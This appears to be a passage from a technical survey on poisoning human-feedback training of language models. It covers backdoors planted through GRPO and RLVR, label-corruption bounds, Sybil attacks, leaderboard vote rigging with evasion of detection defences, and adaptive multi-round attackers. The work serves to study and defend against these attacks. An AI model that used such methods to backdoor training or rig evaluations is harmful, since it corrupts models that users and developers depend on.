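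When the researchers used a weaker version of the initial poisoning, 600 steps of GRPO failed to amplify the behaviour, presumably because it was too rare to earn rewards. The attack also needs a training environment with internet access and a server that stays online during training. A developer who looked for unusual network requests would probably find the attack, but general safety tools missed it. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 answers from the Claude run, and none of the 13 involved the server.

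Sanderson and colleagues regard GRPO as robust to preference poisoning because it uses no preference labels, but that doesn't make it robust to other kinds of poisoning. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can install a safety-bypassing backdoor during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where software checks the answers instead of a reward model.

### Bounds on the worst outcomes

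Theorists can make regret more sensitive to rare failures by averaging over only the worst outcomes. For a share α between 0 and 1, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of a policy is its average reward over the worst α of cases. If α is 0.01, only the worst 1% count. An equivalent definition uses weights:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_q\, \mathbb{E}[qX], \qquad 0 \le q \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[q] = 1.$$

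Here X is the reward. The average is lowest when the weights q put as much weight as possible on the worst cases. With α = 0.01, each case in the worst 1% gets a weight of 100 and the rest get 0.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a regret bound for this measure when an attacker can flip up to C labels. In each of K episodes, their learner carries out a sequence of actions, and a person compares the result with a fixed reference sequence. The reward is linear in d known features, and the learner weights comparisons as RCDB does. Regret is the gap between the best achievable CVaR and that of the learner's policy, added up over all episodes. If the learner knows how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, the main terms are

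$$\tilde O\left(\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}\right).$$

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary regret, and the bound then has the same form as RCDB's. Setting α to 0.01 multiplies the first term, which covers ordinary statistical error, by 10 and the corruption term by 100.

The two factors differ because the weights enter the proof in different ways. The regret in an episode is at most proportional to qu, where q is the outcome's weight and u is the learner's uncertainty about the outcome. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these products is at most √(Σq²) · √(Σu²). No weight exceeds 1/α and the weights average 1, so Σq² is at most about K/α, and its square root contributes a factor of 1/√α. The corruption term comes from episodes in which the learner has reduced a label's weight. All of these episodes could fall among the worst outcomes, where each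 counts 1/α times as much.

With 100 features, a million episodes and α = 0.01, the bound is already uninformative because its statistical term equals the number of episodes, ignoring κ and logarithms. The corruption term reaches the same level with 100 false labels, compared with 10,000 for ordinary regret. Small errors matter more if the learner also has to estimate how likely each outcome is. With α = 0.01, misjudging the frequency of a complete failure by 0.1 percentage points can change the CVaR by 0.1.

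Ni and Lai tested their algorithm in a small simulation with nine options at the start, four possible outcomes and α = 0.2. With 20 false labels over 6,000 episodes, its regret was about 2,600 to 2,700, roughly half that of a version that gave every label full weight. Giving some labels less weight helped, but a typical trigger is far rarer than failures that affect the worst fifth of cases.

CVaR, the average reward over the worst α share of cases, still dilutes a trigger rarer than α, because ordinary cases fill the rest of that share. Suppose a policy gets a reward of 0 when the trigger appears, which happens with probability p, and 1 otherwise. If p is at most α, Ni and Lai's formula gives a CVaR of 1 − p/α. For a trigger that appears once in 100,000 rounds and α = 0.01, the CVaR is 0.999, because the worst 1% of cases includes 999 rounds with a reward of 1 for every round with the trigger.

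The table applies this to the million rounds in the first example. It ignores κ, logarithms and the number of features.

| Worst share α | Regret from the trigger | Statistical term | False labels at which the bound becomes useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 316,000 | 10 |

With α = 0.01, the backdoor adds 100 times as much regret as before, but the statistical term rises tenfold and is still large enough to cover it. The example also favours CVaR by assuming that the model never fails without the trigger. If even the best policy fails completely on 1% of ordinary prompts, its CVaR is already 0 and the backdoor adds no regret.

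To prevent dilution, a developer would have to make α as small as the trigger's frequency. With α = 0.00001, the loss from the backdoor exceeds the statistical term, so honest labels would rule out the backdoor. But the trigger appears in only ten of the million rounds, and falsifying the labels in those ten is enough to make the bound useless. An attacker who alone uses the trigger controls all ten. The developer would also need to know in advance how often the trigger will appear. Past prompts can't provide that estimate for behaviour that starts on a particular date, because the trigger's frequency in them is zero.

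## Feedback from many people, some with interests of their own

A corruption budget limits the number of false labels, regardless of who sent them. In most products, the developer also knows which account each rating came from. Suppose 1,000 honest users each give one label about a coding library, and one attacker gives 1,000 false ones from a single account. The attacker supplies half the labels if the developer pools them, but only about 0.1% if the developer counts each account once.

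A developer who knows which account sent each label can also estimate each person's reward separately and give less weight to people with a poor record. These defenses assume that each account belongs to a different person. If the attacker opens 1,000 accounts and sends one false label from each, the attacker's share returns to half, and no single account looks unusual. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

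### Mean and median with one hostile labeler

Suppose five people repeatedly compare a safe response with an unsafe one. The developer fits a reward to each person's answers and combines the five results. For the four honest people, the safe response leads by 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The fifth person is hostile and answers as if the safe response trails by 10. The mean lead is −1.28, so the unsafe response wins if the developer uses the mean. Using the median keeps the safe response ahead by 0.9. The table shows what happens if the hostile person opens more accounts.

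| Hostile accounts | Mean lead of the safe response | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −1.28 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −3.77 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −5.16 | −10 |

The median barely moves while honest accounts are in the majority. Once hostile accounts outnumber them, it equals whatever the attacker reports.

The hostile person can exaggerate a preference just by choosing between responses, without entering a number like −10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who rates the safe response 0.9 higher picks it only 71% of the time, so a person who always picks the unsafe response appears to have a very strong preference. Pooling the labels limits this exaggeration. If all five people give the same number of labels, the safe response wins about 57% of the comparisons and keeps a lead of 0.27. One hostile person can therefore do much more damage when the developer averages estimated rewards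 instead of pooling labels.

### Removing the incentive to exaggerate

People can also misreport because they want the model to suit them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labelers with different rewards who label a fixed dataset. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across the labelers. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can expect to gain by labeling according to a false reward, whatever the others do.

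Their simplest example has two labelers and two responses. Response A scores 1/2 on each of two features, while response B scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. The first labeler values only the first feature, and the second values only the second. If both are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 3/4, so the developer picks A and the first labeler gets 1/2. If the first labeler instead pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A seems worth nothing to them, its apparent total falls to 1/2, and B wins. The first labeler's reward rises to 3/4, and the second gets nothing.

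In another example, one strategic labeler out of k destroys almost all of the group's reward. The other labelers each care only a little about the response they favour, so their combined preference is no stronger than the most that one labeler can claim, and the strategic labeler wins by claiming that maximum. The example would not work if the others had strong preferences.

A strategyproof method gives labelers no incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any such method can fall short of the best average reward by at least (k − 1)/k in the worst case, where that best average is about 1. With five labelers, the loss is 80%. The proof treats responses as candidates in an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a strategyproof voting rule that can elect three or more candidates must always follow one particular voter. If everyone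 else wants a candidate whom that voter ranks a close second, the group's average reward is only 1/k. A rule that can elect only two candidates avoids this problem, but all the voters may consider both of them nearly worthless. More data would not help, because the loss remains even if the method is given the exact reward each person reports.

The researchers avoid this result by assuming that the developer can raise or lower each feature of the model's behaviour independently. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses maximum likelihood to estimate the weight each labeler's reward gives to each feature, and finds a range of plausible weights around each estimate. For each feature, it takes the median of the labelers' weights. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians possible within those ranges.

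If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. Suppose a labeler wants more of some feature. If the median weight is positive, the policy already provides as much of the feature as it can. If the median is negative, the labeler's honest weight is already above it, so exaggerating doesn't move it. Estimation error weakens this protection, but the gain from lying is still at most of order $c\sqrt{d/n}$. Here n is the number of comparisons per labeler, d is the number of features, and c is larger when the comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. The policy's shortfall in average reward is at most of order

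$$\sqrt{d/k} + c\,k\sqrt{d/n}.$$

The bound depends heavily on the assumption about independent features, which fails in the example with responses A and B, where the developer cannot get the first feature of B along with the second feature of A. The bound also requires a lot of data. If c is 1, its second term falls to the size of the first only when n is about k³. With 1,000 labelers, each would have to make a billion comparisons.

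Another problem with the first term is that it relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of labelers grows. According to the proof, this happens in any population without extreme outliers, but it is true of a symmetric population and not of a lopsided one. Suppose 60% of users find an extra security check slightly annoying, with a weight of −0.1, while 40% badly need it, with a weight of 0.9. The mean weight is 0.3, but with enough labelers the median settles at −0.1, so the algorithm removes the check. The median protects the majority from people who exaggerate, but it is also unaffected by how strongly a minority feels.

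### Giving accurate labelers more weight

Another approach is to reward people for accuracy. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask each of N labelers to report the probability that one response is better than another. The system combines the reports in a weighted average and trains the model with DPO. Customers' experience then reveals which response was really better, and the system updates each labeler's weight:

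$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\,(1 - \alpha\, e_{i,t}).$$

Here $e_{i,t}$ is labeler i's average squared error in round t, and α sets how strongly errors count. Regret is the combined report's total squared error over T rounds minus that of the single most accurate labeler.

Plain averaging gives linear regret because it never shifts weight toward the more accurate labelers. Suppose one labeler is always right and the other four are always wrong. With equal weights, the combined report gives the better response a probability of 0.2, for a squared error of 0.64 in every round. The best labeler's error is zero, so the regret is 640 after 1,000 rounds.

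Reweighting limits the regret to $3\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$. With five labelers, this bound is about 27 over 100 rounds and 269 over 10,000, so the bound per round falls from 0.27 to 0.027. The proof uses the total weight, which falls quickly whenever the combined report has a large error but can never drop below the best labeler's weight. The combined report therefore cannot keep doing much worse than that labeler.

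The squared error also encourages honesty. A labeler who believes the probability is q and reports r expects an error of $(r - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$, which is smallest when r equals q. Hao and Duan conclude that honest reports maximise a labeler's total weight over time. But a labeler's influence depends on their share of the weight, which they can increase by doing well when others do badly. With five labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α to 0.12. If all five labelers have equal weight and four of them report 90%, a fifth who believes the probability is 50% gets the largest expected share in the next round by reporting about 48.5%. This incentive to lie is small, and it shrinks in longer runs because α gets smaller.

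Hao and Duan also show that taking the median gives linear regret and can lead every labeler to report the same arbitrary number. Their labelers want weight, so under a median rule they try to guess the middle report. This result is compatible with Kleine Buening and colleagues' case for the median in strategyproof RLHF, because their labelers want a particular policy and guessing the middle report doesn't help them get it.

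The most demanding assumption is that the system learns the true preference after every round. If it learns this from customers' ratings, an attacker who controls enough customer accounts can corrupt the standard the system uses to judge its labelers. The regret also measures errors in predicted preferences, so bounding it does not bound true regret. Hao and Duan tested the method only on synthetic preferences, with randomly generated true answers.

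When the revealed answers are trustworthy, reweighting works well against a labeler who always lies. Suppose customers prefer the first response in 90% of comparisons, four labelers report 90%, and a hostile fifth labeler reports 10%. After 100 rounds, the hostile labeler's share of the weight has fallen from 20% to less than 0.01%. If that labeler instead lies about only one prompt in 50, the share is still about 18%. An attacker interested in a single topic can therefore stay influential by being honest about everything else.

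New accounts are also a problem. Hao and Duan's group of labelers never changes, and every labeler's weight starts at 1 and can only fall. In the same example, an honest labeler's weight is 0.34 after 100 rounds, so a new account starting at 1 would count about three times as much. A developer could give new accounts very little weight at first, but would then learn slowly from honest newcomers.

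### Several imperfect sources

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that gets a label from each of M sources in every round. The sources could be people, reward models or automated tests. All of them compare the learner's output with the output of a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's output with probability $p_k^*$ in round k, and source m prefers it with probability $p_k^m$. Over K rounds, every source must satisfy

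$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k^m - p_k^*| \le \omega.$$

The limit ω plays the same part as the corruption budget, but it measures how far each source's probabilities drift from the ideal ones. Their algorithm, RL-MSIP, has regret of order

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega,$$

leaving out logarithms and the number of features. Regret here is the loss in the ideal judge's preference probability. The bound takes this form when the learner knows how its actions lead to outcomes. Otherwise the regret gains another term of order √K, which extra sources cannot reduce because each round still produces only one new outcome to learn from.

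With a million rounds and 100 sources, the first term is 100, compared with 1,000 for a single source. If ω is also 100, the total is about 200. Shi and colleagues prove that a learner that treats all feedback as ideal can have regret of order ω√K, or 100,000 in this example. Such a learner allows only for random errors, so a small bias can make it rule out the true reward. Adding sources does not remove a bias they share. RL-MSIP avoids this by giving uncertain comparisons less weight, much as RCDB does.

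Even mild bias exceeds this budget if it persists. A source whose probabilities are always off by one percentage point has a total deviation of 10,000 over a million rounds, which is 100 times the statistical term.

The bound is also weak when only one source is a saboteur, because ω must cover the worst source. Suppose the ideal judge prefers one output 73% of the time and one source in five always reverses this. That source deviates by 0.46 a round, so ω grows linearly with the number of rounds and the bound becomes useless. Yet the other four sources are perfect, and the pooled labels still favour the right output. Shi and colleagues prove that regret of order ω is unavoidable, but their proof uses a case where every source fails at once, so it doesn't rule out a better guarantee when most sources are honest.

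### People whom incentives cannot move

A programmer who always approves answers that recommend their own library may report honestly if lying reduces their influence over the model. But when a saboteur wants the model to write insecure code, even an honest report of that preference is harmful. A strategyproof method removes the benefit of misreporting preferences, but it still treats the preference for insecure code as one person's legitimate interest.

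Rewarding accuracy doesn't solve this either, because a saboteur can build up weight with accurate reports and then use it up on a few false ones. In the example with five labelers, someone who reports honestly for 90 rounds still has a fifth of the total weight when they start to lie. A cap on each account's influence does limit a saboteur, provided that accounts are hard to obtain.

### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

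Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, lets researchers study false votes at a realistic scale. A user writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and publishes a ranking. The votes don't directly train a model, but they are preference pairs from the public, and developers benefit from a high rank.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attack using records of about 1.7 million votes. The attacker must first identify which model wrote each answer. Given suitable prompts, a simple classifier that counted words could distinguish most models from the others with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes only when the target model appears, so most of their prompts lead to no vote.

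| Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues estimate that such an attack would cost about $440 without defences, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Limiting each account to 100 prompts would raise the cost, because the move from fifth to first would then take 2,060 accounts. They estimate that rejecting repeated prompts would add $2.20 per prompt, or about $450,000 for that move, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each prompt.

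That second estimate now looks too high. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a single classifier to recognise 25 models, and it also worked well on prompts not seen in training. They found a more efficient attack too, which uses votes between other models because the target appears in only about 1% of comparisons. If the target ranks just below model B, a vote for model C over B lowers B's score and may let the target overtake it. With 20,000 new votes, attackers raised their targets by about ten places on average when they voted in every comparison, and by about four when they tried to influence only the target's own comparisons. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are competing.

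Defences that look for unusual accounts helped until the attacker adapted. Suspending accounts that repeatedly abstained removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. Huang and colleagues also tested whether an account's votes differed from those of ordinary users, but an attacker could pass by using the public ranking to vote normally whenever the target was absent. Min and colleagues studied an attack that used every comparison and found that making about 20% of its votes normal cut the detection rate to 20% but reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%.

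An attacker with many accounts can also keep each one's record short, leaving little history to judge it by. Min and colleagues therefore tried judging each vote separately, discarding any vote against a model that past results gave more than a 70% chance of winning. Their attacks still raised a model six or seven places. The filter also discards honest votes for the weaker model. If a model really wins 75% of its comparisons with a rival, discarding the other 25% makes it appear to win all of them.

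In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added false votes to a dataset of about 100,000 public votes on 55 models. Adding at most 10,000 raised some models by up to 20 places, and fewer than 2,000 could be enough to gain two or three. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. A large leaderboard therefore takes more false votes to rig, but an attacker who controls a fixed share of the votes gains almost as much as on a small one.

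Fleisig and colleagues also found an attack that works without false votes. The attacker writes prompts in a language where the target model does unusually well and votes for the better answer each time. Adding comparisons in Croatian, for example, raised one Llama model from 38th place to 23rd. The corruption budget is zero, so neither identity checks nor rewards for honesty would stop the attack. Giving each language or topic a fixed share of the ranking would help, although an attacker could look for a category the site doesn't track.

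In all three studies, the researchers ran simulations and did not try to change the live ranking. Chatbot Arena's developers said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate it. The evidence that ratings can poison a language model also comes from an experiment, *LLM Hypnosis*, in which the attacker was simulated. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of its March 2016 launch after users got it to post abusive messages, but they did this by talking to it, not by rating its answers.

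### Monitoring feedback accounts

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording which account sends each rating, how reliably the developer has verified the account's identity, and how often it sends feedback. The paper also suggests looking for ratings that arrive at regular intervals and for sudden changes within a group of accounts, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region. Its examples of attacks by networks of automated accounts are hypothetical, and it does not test how well the monitoring works.

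Someone with 1,000 accounts could avoid many of these signals by sending one rating from each, at irregular times and from different places. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also propose checking whether less safe answers receive higher ratings than safer ones, a pattern that spreading the ratings over more accounts would not hide. But this check needs a safety score that detects the problem, and honest users who overlook a flaw could produce the same pattern. A developer could therefore learn from the check that the feedback is harmful, but not whether anyone is attacking.

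## Attackers who respond to each update of the model

An attacker who queries each new version of a model can see what the last batch of false feedback achieved and adjust the next one. RCDB's bound covers this behaviour because it holds however the attacker chooses the C labels to falsify. If the attacker falsifies more than C labels, the remaining guarantees mostly concern observed regret, which is not a sensible measure when feedback depends on what the model did earlier.

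### Regret when feedback reacts to the learner

Observed regret compares the learner's loss with the loss of a fixed choice on the same feedback. If an attacker reacts to the learner, a different choice would have drawn different feedback. Write $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ for the loss in round t after the choices $x_1$ to $x_t$. The observed regret against always choosing y is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x_t) - f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)\big].$$

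The comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the attacker reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly makes others. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, replace it with policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by choosing y from the start:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) \;-\; \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

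Suppose a learner chooses between A and B for 1,000 rounds, with no loss in round 1. If the learner starts with A, the attacker reports a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner chooses. If it starts with B, every later loss is 0. A learner that starts with A loses 999 in total, but its observed regret is 0 because always choosing B would also have lost 999 on the same feedback. Its policy regret is 999 because the attacker would have reported no losses if the learner had always chosen B.

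No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every such attacker. An attacker who knows the algorithm can find the option it is most likely to choose first and, if it does choose that option, impose a loss of 1 in every later round. With two options, this happens with probability at least one half, so the expected policy regret is at least about 500 over 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T. Minimising observed regret can also encourage bad choices. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm could keep observed regret low by finding an action that provokes the attacker into assigning a loss of 1 to every action, and then repeating it. The algorithm would suffer the maximum loss, but its observed regret would stay low because every alternative would have the same loss on that feedback.

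A guarantee becomes possible if the attacker has a short memory. An attacker has memory m if each loss depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. The learner can then make the same choice for a batch of τ rounds and update only on the batch's average loss. Earlier choices affect at most the first m rounds of each batch. If the original algorithm has observed regret R(J) over J rounds, and τ is larger than m, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

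$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

With a million rounds, R(J) = √J, a memory of 10 and batches of 1,000, the bound is about 42,600, compared with 1,000 for the original algorithm's observed regret. With the best batch size, the bound grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of √T.

A model that keeps the same weights between updates resembles the batched learner. But the regret guarantee requires each batch to last longer than the attacker's memory, and an attacker who reacts to what the model did yesterday has a memory spanning several of Cursor's five-hour update cycles. If the attacker kept notes for a month, the developer would have to update less often than once a month for the guarantee to hold.

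*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes ordinary regret against an adaptive adversary as lacking "any natural interpretation". Policy regret corrects the comparison, but it does not account for false feedback because it still measures the reported losses rather than the true reward. In the steering attack by Ma and Zhou, the attacker fixes the false losses in advance and is therefore memoryless, so policy regret and observed regret are the same. Both stay low while the learner adopts the attacker's target.

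### Exploiting a learner that trusts past totals

An opponent can also exploit a low-regret learner without falsifying anything. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game in which one player follows a learning algorithm and the other plans its moves around that algorithm. The table is a version of the paper's example. Each cell lists the planner's payoff first and the learner's second.

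| Planner's choice | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner profits only from Bottom against Right. If the planner announced a fixed mix of Top and Bottom with more than half Bottom, the learner would switch to Middle. With Bottom at half or less, the planner averages at most 0 a round. The best average the planner can get from an announced mix, here 0, is called the Stackelberg value.

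The planner can do much better by timing the two moves. Suppose the learner always picks the option with the highest total so far, and the planner plays Top for 500 rounds. Left's total reaches 50, Right's stays at 0 and Middle's falls to −500, so the learner plays Left. The planner then plays Bottom for 500 rounds. Left's lead disappears after about 50 of them and the learner moves to Right, where the planner gets 2 a round for about 450 rounds and finishes with about 900 instead of 0. Middle would now give the learner more in every round, but the learner doesn't switch because Middle's total doesn't recover to 0 until the game ends.

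The learner's observed regret is at most 1, because it finishes with a total of about 0 and no fixed choice would have earned more. Deng and colleagues show that in some games a planner can earn more than the Stackelberg value against any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely picks an option whose past total is clearly lower than another's. Common versions of Exp3 are mean-based. A model retrained on every pair collected so far may be similarly slow to change, since new comparisons must outweigh old ones. An attacker could use accurate feedback to build up evidence for a response, then profit when circumstances change and the model still favors that response.

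A stricter measure, swap regret, detects the problem. It is the amount the learner would have gained by replacing one choice with another in only the rounds where it made that choice. In the example, replacing Right with Middle gains about 450. Deng and colleagues prove that a planner facing a learner with sublinear swap regret can't beat the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round. The same limit holds if the learner has only two options, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss. But the planner can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. An attacker who controls all the labels doesn't need more than that, because consistently favouring the target is enough.

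Deng and colleagues describe finding the best plan as steering a point whose coordinates are the learner's past totals, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that computing optimal play against mean-based learners is hard. This difficulty gives the learner little protection, since the two-step plan in the example already earns a fixed amount per round.

### A certified limit on long-run damage

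A developer can ask how much damage any attacker could do to a particular training rule, instead of measuring regret. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes upper limits on this damage, called certificates. In the paper's setting, the learner receives one data point at a time. With probability ε the point comes from an attacker who has seen the whole history of the model's parameters, and otherwise it comes from a fixed honest distribution. The attacker can choose any point within a permitted set, which might exclude extreme values that the developer rejects.

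The attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. The state is the model's current parameters, θ, and the action is the false data point, z. The next parameters, θ′, depend on θ, z, the training rule and chance. The attacker wants to maximise the long-run average of some damage function, ℓ(θ).

Searching through every strategy is infeasible, but duality gives a limit without the search. For any suitable function h of the parameters,

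$$\text{average damage} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\,z}\;\big\{\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[h(\theta')] - h(\theta)\big\}.$$

The function h can be thought of as a store of future damage. Over a long run, the rises and falls in h cancel, so adding its expected change to ℓ leaves the average of ℓ the same. That average can't exceed the maximum of the sum, which gives the bound. Every choice of h gives a valid bound, and the developer looks for the h that gives the smallest one. Bose and colleagues restrict h to quadratic functions so that a computer can do this efficiently.

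Their simplest case is estimating an average with the rule

$$\theta' = (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta z,$$

where the learning rate η sets how far each point moves the estimate. Suppose the true average is 0, honest points have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker supplies 5% of the points and can choose anything between −10 and 10. Always sending 10 moves the estimate to 0.5 on average. An adaptive attacker can do a little better by sending 10 when the estimate is positive and −10 when it is negative. The table gives squared errors, with the certificate calculated from the best quadratic h.

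| Learning rate | Error with no attack | Error if the attacker always sends 10 | Certified limit for any attacker | Rounds to close half the gap after the true average changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 693 |

Updating the model slowly removes most of what the attacker gains by reacting to each update, but the error never falls below (0.05 × 10)² = 0.25. Slow updates also delay the learner's response to genuine changes in preferences.

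Bose and colleagues choose settings by minimising the ordinary loss plus a weight times the certificate, averaged over simulated or related datasets. A larger weight makes the learner more robust but less accurate. One setting they consider pulls the estimate towards zero. In the example, a pull strong enough to halve the long-run estimate would help if the true average were 0.2. The error without an attack would rise from 0 to 0.1, but the worst average error under attack would fall from 0.5 to 0.35. If the true average were 2, the same pull would cause an error of 1 without an attack and a worst average error of 1.25 under attack. Pulling towards a fixed point reduces the worst average error only when that point is closer to the truth than the estimate would be under the worst attack.

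The other defence they tested for estimating averages adds random noise to each update. They tuned it on ten random 20-dimensional distributions, tested it on 50 others, and report much lower error than without a defence. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because in a linear rule like this one, independent noise adds its own error and removes none of the attacker's. The certificate also rises with the noise in the printed formula, so the reported gain needs another explanation.

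The experiments with linear classifiers are more convincing. Bose and colleagues reduced images to 30 features from a pretrained network and let the attacker control 1% to 5% of the training points. They tried two attacks that followed the gradient of the damage and one that flipped labels. The damage always stayed below the certificate. They repeated the test with a linear reward model on HelpSteer, a dataset of language-model responses that people have scored for qualities such as helpfulness. Poor choices of learning rate and regularisation made the reward model much more vulnerable, and the certificates identified those choices.

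ServiceNow, where one of the four researchers was based, suggests in its summary of this work, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, that the framework can protect reward models in reinforcement learning. So far that applies only to a linear model with 30 features extracted by a separate, frozen network. A quadratic h for 30 features has about 500 adjustable numbers, whereas one for all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would have about 2 × 10¹⁹. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. In the framework, the honest data also comes from a fixed distribution, but in a preference stream the model's own responses determine what people rate. ε is the attacker's share of all the data, so the certificate doesn't cover someone who supplies most of the feedback on one topic.

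### Letting less feedback through

A guarantee can cover a large model if the feedback can influence it in only a few ways. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2025) proposes BBoxER, which makes random changes to a model and keeps or rejects them by comparing versions. The comparison could be a majority vote among users. A false vote then has no effect unless it changes the winner, whereas in DPO every false label moves the weights.

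For b comparisons with s votes each, of which an attacker can change m per comparison, they bound the chance that the attacker alters the final model by

$$b\,\frac{2m+1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

The votes in one comparison can depend on earlier results, so the bound covers an attacker who watches each version. But with 300 comparisons and a million votes in each, the bound exceeds 1 at only four false votes per comparison. The constant also looks too small when two versions are equally good. A million honest votes would land within 100 of a tie about 16% of the time, but the formula gives 8% for one comparison with 100 false votes.

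The method does better when voters clearly prefer one version. If 51% of a million voters favour it, the attacker has to change about 10,000 votes. Labiad and colleagues improved the mathematical reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with a few hundred evaluations, so the approach can work on real language models. But it extracts far less from each round of feedback than ordinary training does, and voters judging overall quality could easily miss a fault in one obscure library.

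### Small changes over many rounds

The closest experiment to a repeated attack on a deployed model is in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025). A model generates pictures, users pick the ones they like, and the developer trains the next version on those picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that this loop maximises expected reward when users are honest. Wei and Zhang add a rival company that pays people to pick badly. The rival samples each new version, asks its own customers what they prefer, and works out which preference labels to flip. It also tries to keep the false preferences close to the real ones so that they don't look suspicious.

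The experiment used an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of picture. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated selection kept 25,000 for training. The simulated users preferred some classes to others, with rewards from 1 to 10. After one round with honest choices, the average reward was 6.36. When the attacker flipped 20% of the labels, the average was between 5.47 and 5.65, depending on the method. A model that produced every class equally often would score 5.5, so the attack roughly cancelled one round of learning. Over further rounds, the reward kept falling until the model mostly produced the least popular classes. The pictures still looked good, so a test of image quality would have missed the attack.

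Random flips did much less damage, and their effects varied between runs. The comparison doesn't show how much the attacker gained from watching each version of the model, because the planned attack also chose its flips more carefully. A better comparison would be an attacker that chose its flips carefully before the first round.

Wei and Zhang's model of the loop shows how small biases accumulate. Suppose users choose between two responses at a time, and the next version reproduces the chosen responses in the same proportions. If a fraction p of responses is unsafe, and the unsafe response wins a mixed pair with probability w, then one round changes p by

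$$p(1-p)(2w-1).$$

If honest users prefer the safe response 55% of the time and there is no attacker, the share of unsafe responses falls from 50% to 1% in about 46 rounds. If 10% of users are attackers who always choose the unsafe response, it wins 50.5% of mixed pairs, and its share climbs from 1% to 50% in about 450 rounds, or three months at five hours per round. No single update during that climb changes the share by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. If only 8% of users were attackers, the unsafe response would slowly disappear.

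Feedback can change in response to a model even without an attacker, because people get used to what they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' tastes shift towards the model's past outputs. When the developer trained only on users' picks, the model settled on a single output, and which one depended on which had the advantage at the start. An attacker might therefore need to act only early on, because honest users would then keep the attacker's chosen output in place. This is a conjecture, since the paper did not study attackers.

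No published experiment appears to have tested an attacker who poisons a language model over several rounds of online or iterative DPO and adapts to each version. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists gradual poisoning over multiple learning cycles as future work. Yang and colleagues cite only one attack on online RLHF, the one on P2R, which was tested on a simulated grid. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned up to three stages of training, but each stage used a dataset prepared in advance. It is therefore unknown how much an attacker gains by adapting to a language model's updates, or whether honest feedback would undo the damage between rounds.

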